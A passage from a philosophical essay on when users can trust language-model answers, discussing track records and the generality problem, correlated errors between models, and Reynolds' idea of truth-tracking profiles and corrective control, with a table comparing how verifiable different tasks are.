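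This is a reasonable defence of simulations, but it is less convincing for language models. A climate simulation implements equations that physicists wrote down, so they can check the program against the equations. Language models have no comparable specification, so assessors mostly have to rely on a model's track record and on robustness tests, such as changing the names in a problem.

A model's record also has to come from the right class of cases. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing that class the *generality problem*, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman are its best-known proponents. Suppose a model has answered 10,000 questions about rental contracts and got 1% wrong. It got 40% wrong on the 100 about Scottish contracts, but none wrong on the three about Scottish farmland. A user now asks about a fourth contract for Scottish farmland. The user could estimate the error rate as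 1% from the whole record or 40% from the Scottish contracts. The three farmland contracts are the most similar cases, but three correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level.

Neither reliabilism nor more data on contracts in general would settle which of these figures the user should rely on, but knowledge of the representations could. If the assessors knew that the model treats every contract as if English law applied, they would know that the country matters and the farmland probably doesn't. They could also predict that the model's answers will be wrong where Scottish and English law differ.

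What the record measured also matters. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that what a model represents depends on norms for its use, and that a chatbot represents a class of appropriate texts, not the world. Using a map of Lisbon to find your way around Brussels is a misuse of the map, not a sign that it is inaccurate. If Ruyant is right, a long record of answers that people found appropriate supports trust that the next answer will be appropriate too. It supports trust that the answer will be true only if people mostly find true answers appropriate and false ones inappropriate.

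### The comparison with people

We trust accountants and doctors without examining their brains, partly because we can assume that their minds resemble our own. But the comparison with models is still somewhat useful, because people aren't perfectly predictable either, and they also know when they are being tested, as drivers do when they take a driving test.

Besides relying on similarity between minds, society uses checks such as audits and second medical opinions. These checks work best when the people involved make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors independently will both miss only 1%, but if they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. Copies of one model share all their weaknesses, and different models may share many. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Some agreement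 is expected because most of those translations were probably correct, but the researchers caution that it isn't independent confirmation.

A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug harms their own patients, whereas a model with the same mistake could harm patients in every clinic that uses it. Two hundred doctors who are each wrong about one drug in a hundred will mostly be wrong about different drugs, and their colleagues will notice the mistakes. The comparison with people is therefore a good argument against demanding full knowledge of a model's representations, but it doesn't justify trusting a model as much as a person with the same test score.

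### Truth-tracking profiles

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, proposes assessing the whole arrangement a model works in, including its records, tools, sensors, checkers and human reviewers. A *truth-tracking profile* describes the routes by which facts can influence the arrangement's outputs and how these routes check one another. Reynolds accepts that a model's words may refer, but argues that this leaves open whether the arrangement can catch a new error.

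Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead," which means the same whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model trained on many similar reports. If the instrument drifts, standard samples and later measurements can expose the error. Past measurements may also have influenced the model's sentence, because people corrected many of the reports it trained on. Reynolds calls this inherited influence *derivative answerability*. It can't help with a new sample, for which there must still be a way to check the claim and correct it.

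An arrangement has *corrective control* if it receives evidence about the fact in question, the check is independent enough of what it checks, someone or something can trace a discrepancy to its source, and the resulting revision improves the answer. Lean meets these conditions for the steps of a proof, since an error message points to the faulty expression and the model can replace it. Lean fails the first condition for the meaning of a statement, because its kernel receives no evidence about what the author intended. Revision can even make the answer worse, as it did for some of GPT-5.2's translations.

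Reynolds predicts that each remedy will help only with tasks that lack the route it supplies. Letting a model search documents should help when it lacks a record, and having it compare several of its own answers should help when those answers are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since Lean's messages helped much more with form than with meaning. But they don't test the theory, because anyone would have expected those results without it. Reynolds sets a harder test, which nobody has run yet. The theory must predict the results of new combinations of routes and tasks more accurately than an account that considers only how much relevant information the arrangement has.

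The proposal helps show when Moore's demand matters, even if that test fails. Knowledge of the representations is most useful when the answer can't be checked against the facts at the time. The table applies this to several kinds of task.

| Task | What checks the output | What remains unverified | Would knowing the representations help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| proving a given formal statement | a proof checker | whether the checker has a relevant bug | hardly at all |
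| translating a statement into Lean | Lean checks the form; a reader compares the meaning | whether all the definitions mean what the reader thinks | a little, to suggest which conditions a model tends to drop |
| planning with complete rules | a program that simulates the plan | whether the rules describe the real situation | hardly at all |
| writing software | running it on test inputs | other inputs, and the safety of the packages it installs | somewhat, to choose the inputs |
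| judging whether a document supports a claim | people who mark a sample of answers | unfamiliar kinds of document, and whether both concern the same thing | yes, to identify the cases where the record doesn't apply |
| recognising pedestrians for a self-driving car | labelled images and test drives | rare scenes, and new tasks that reuse the same concepts | yes, including what each concept refers to |
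| advice whose results take years to appear | expert opinion, and little else at first | most of it | more than anywhere else |
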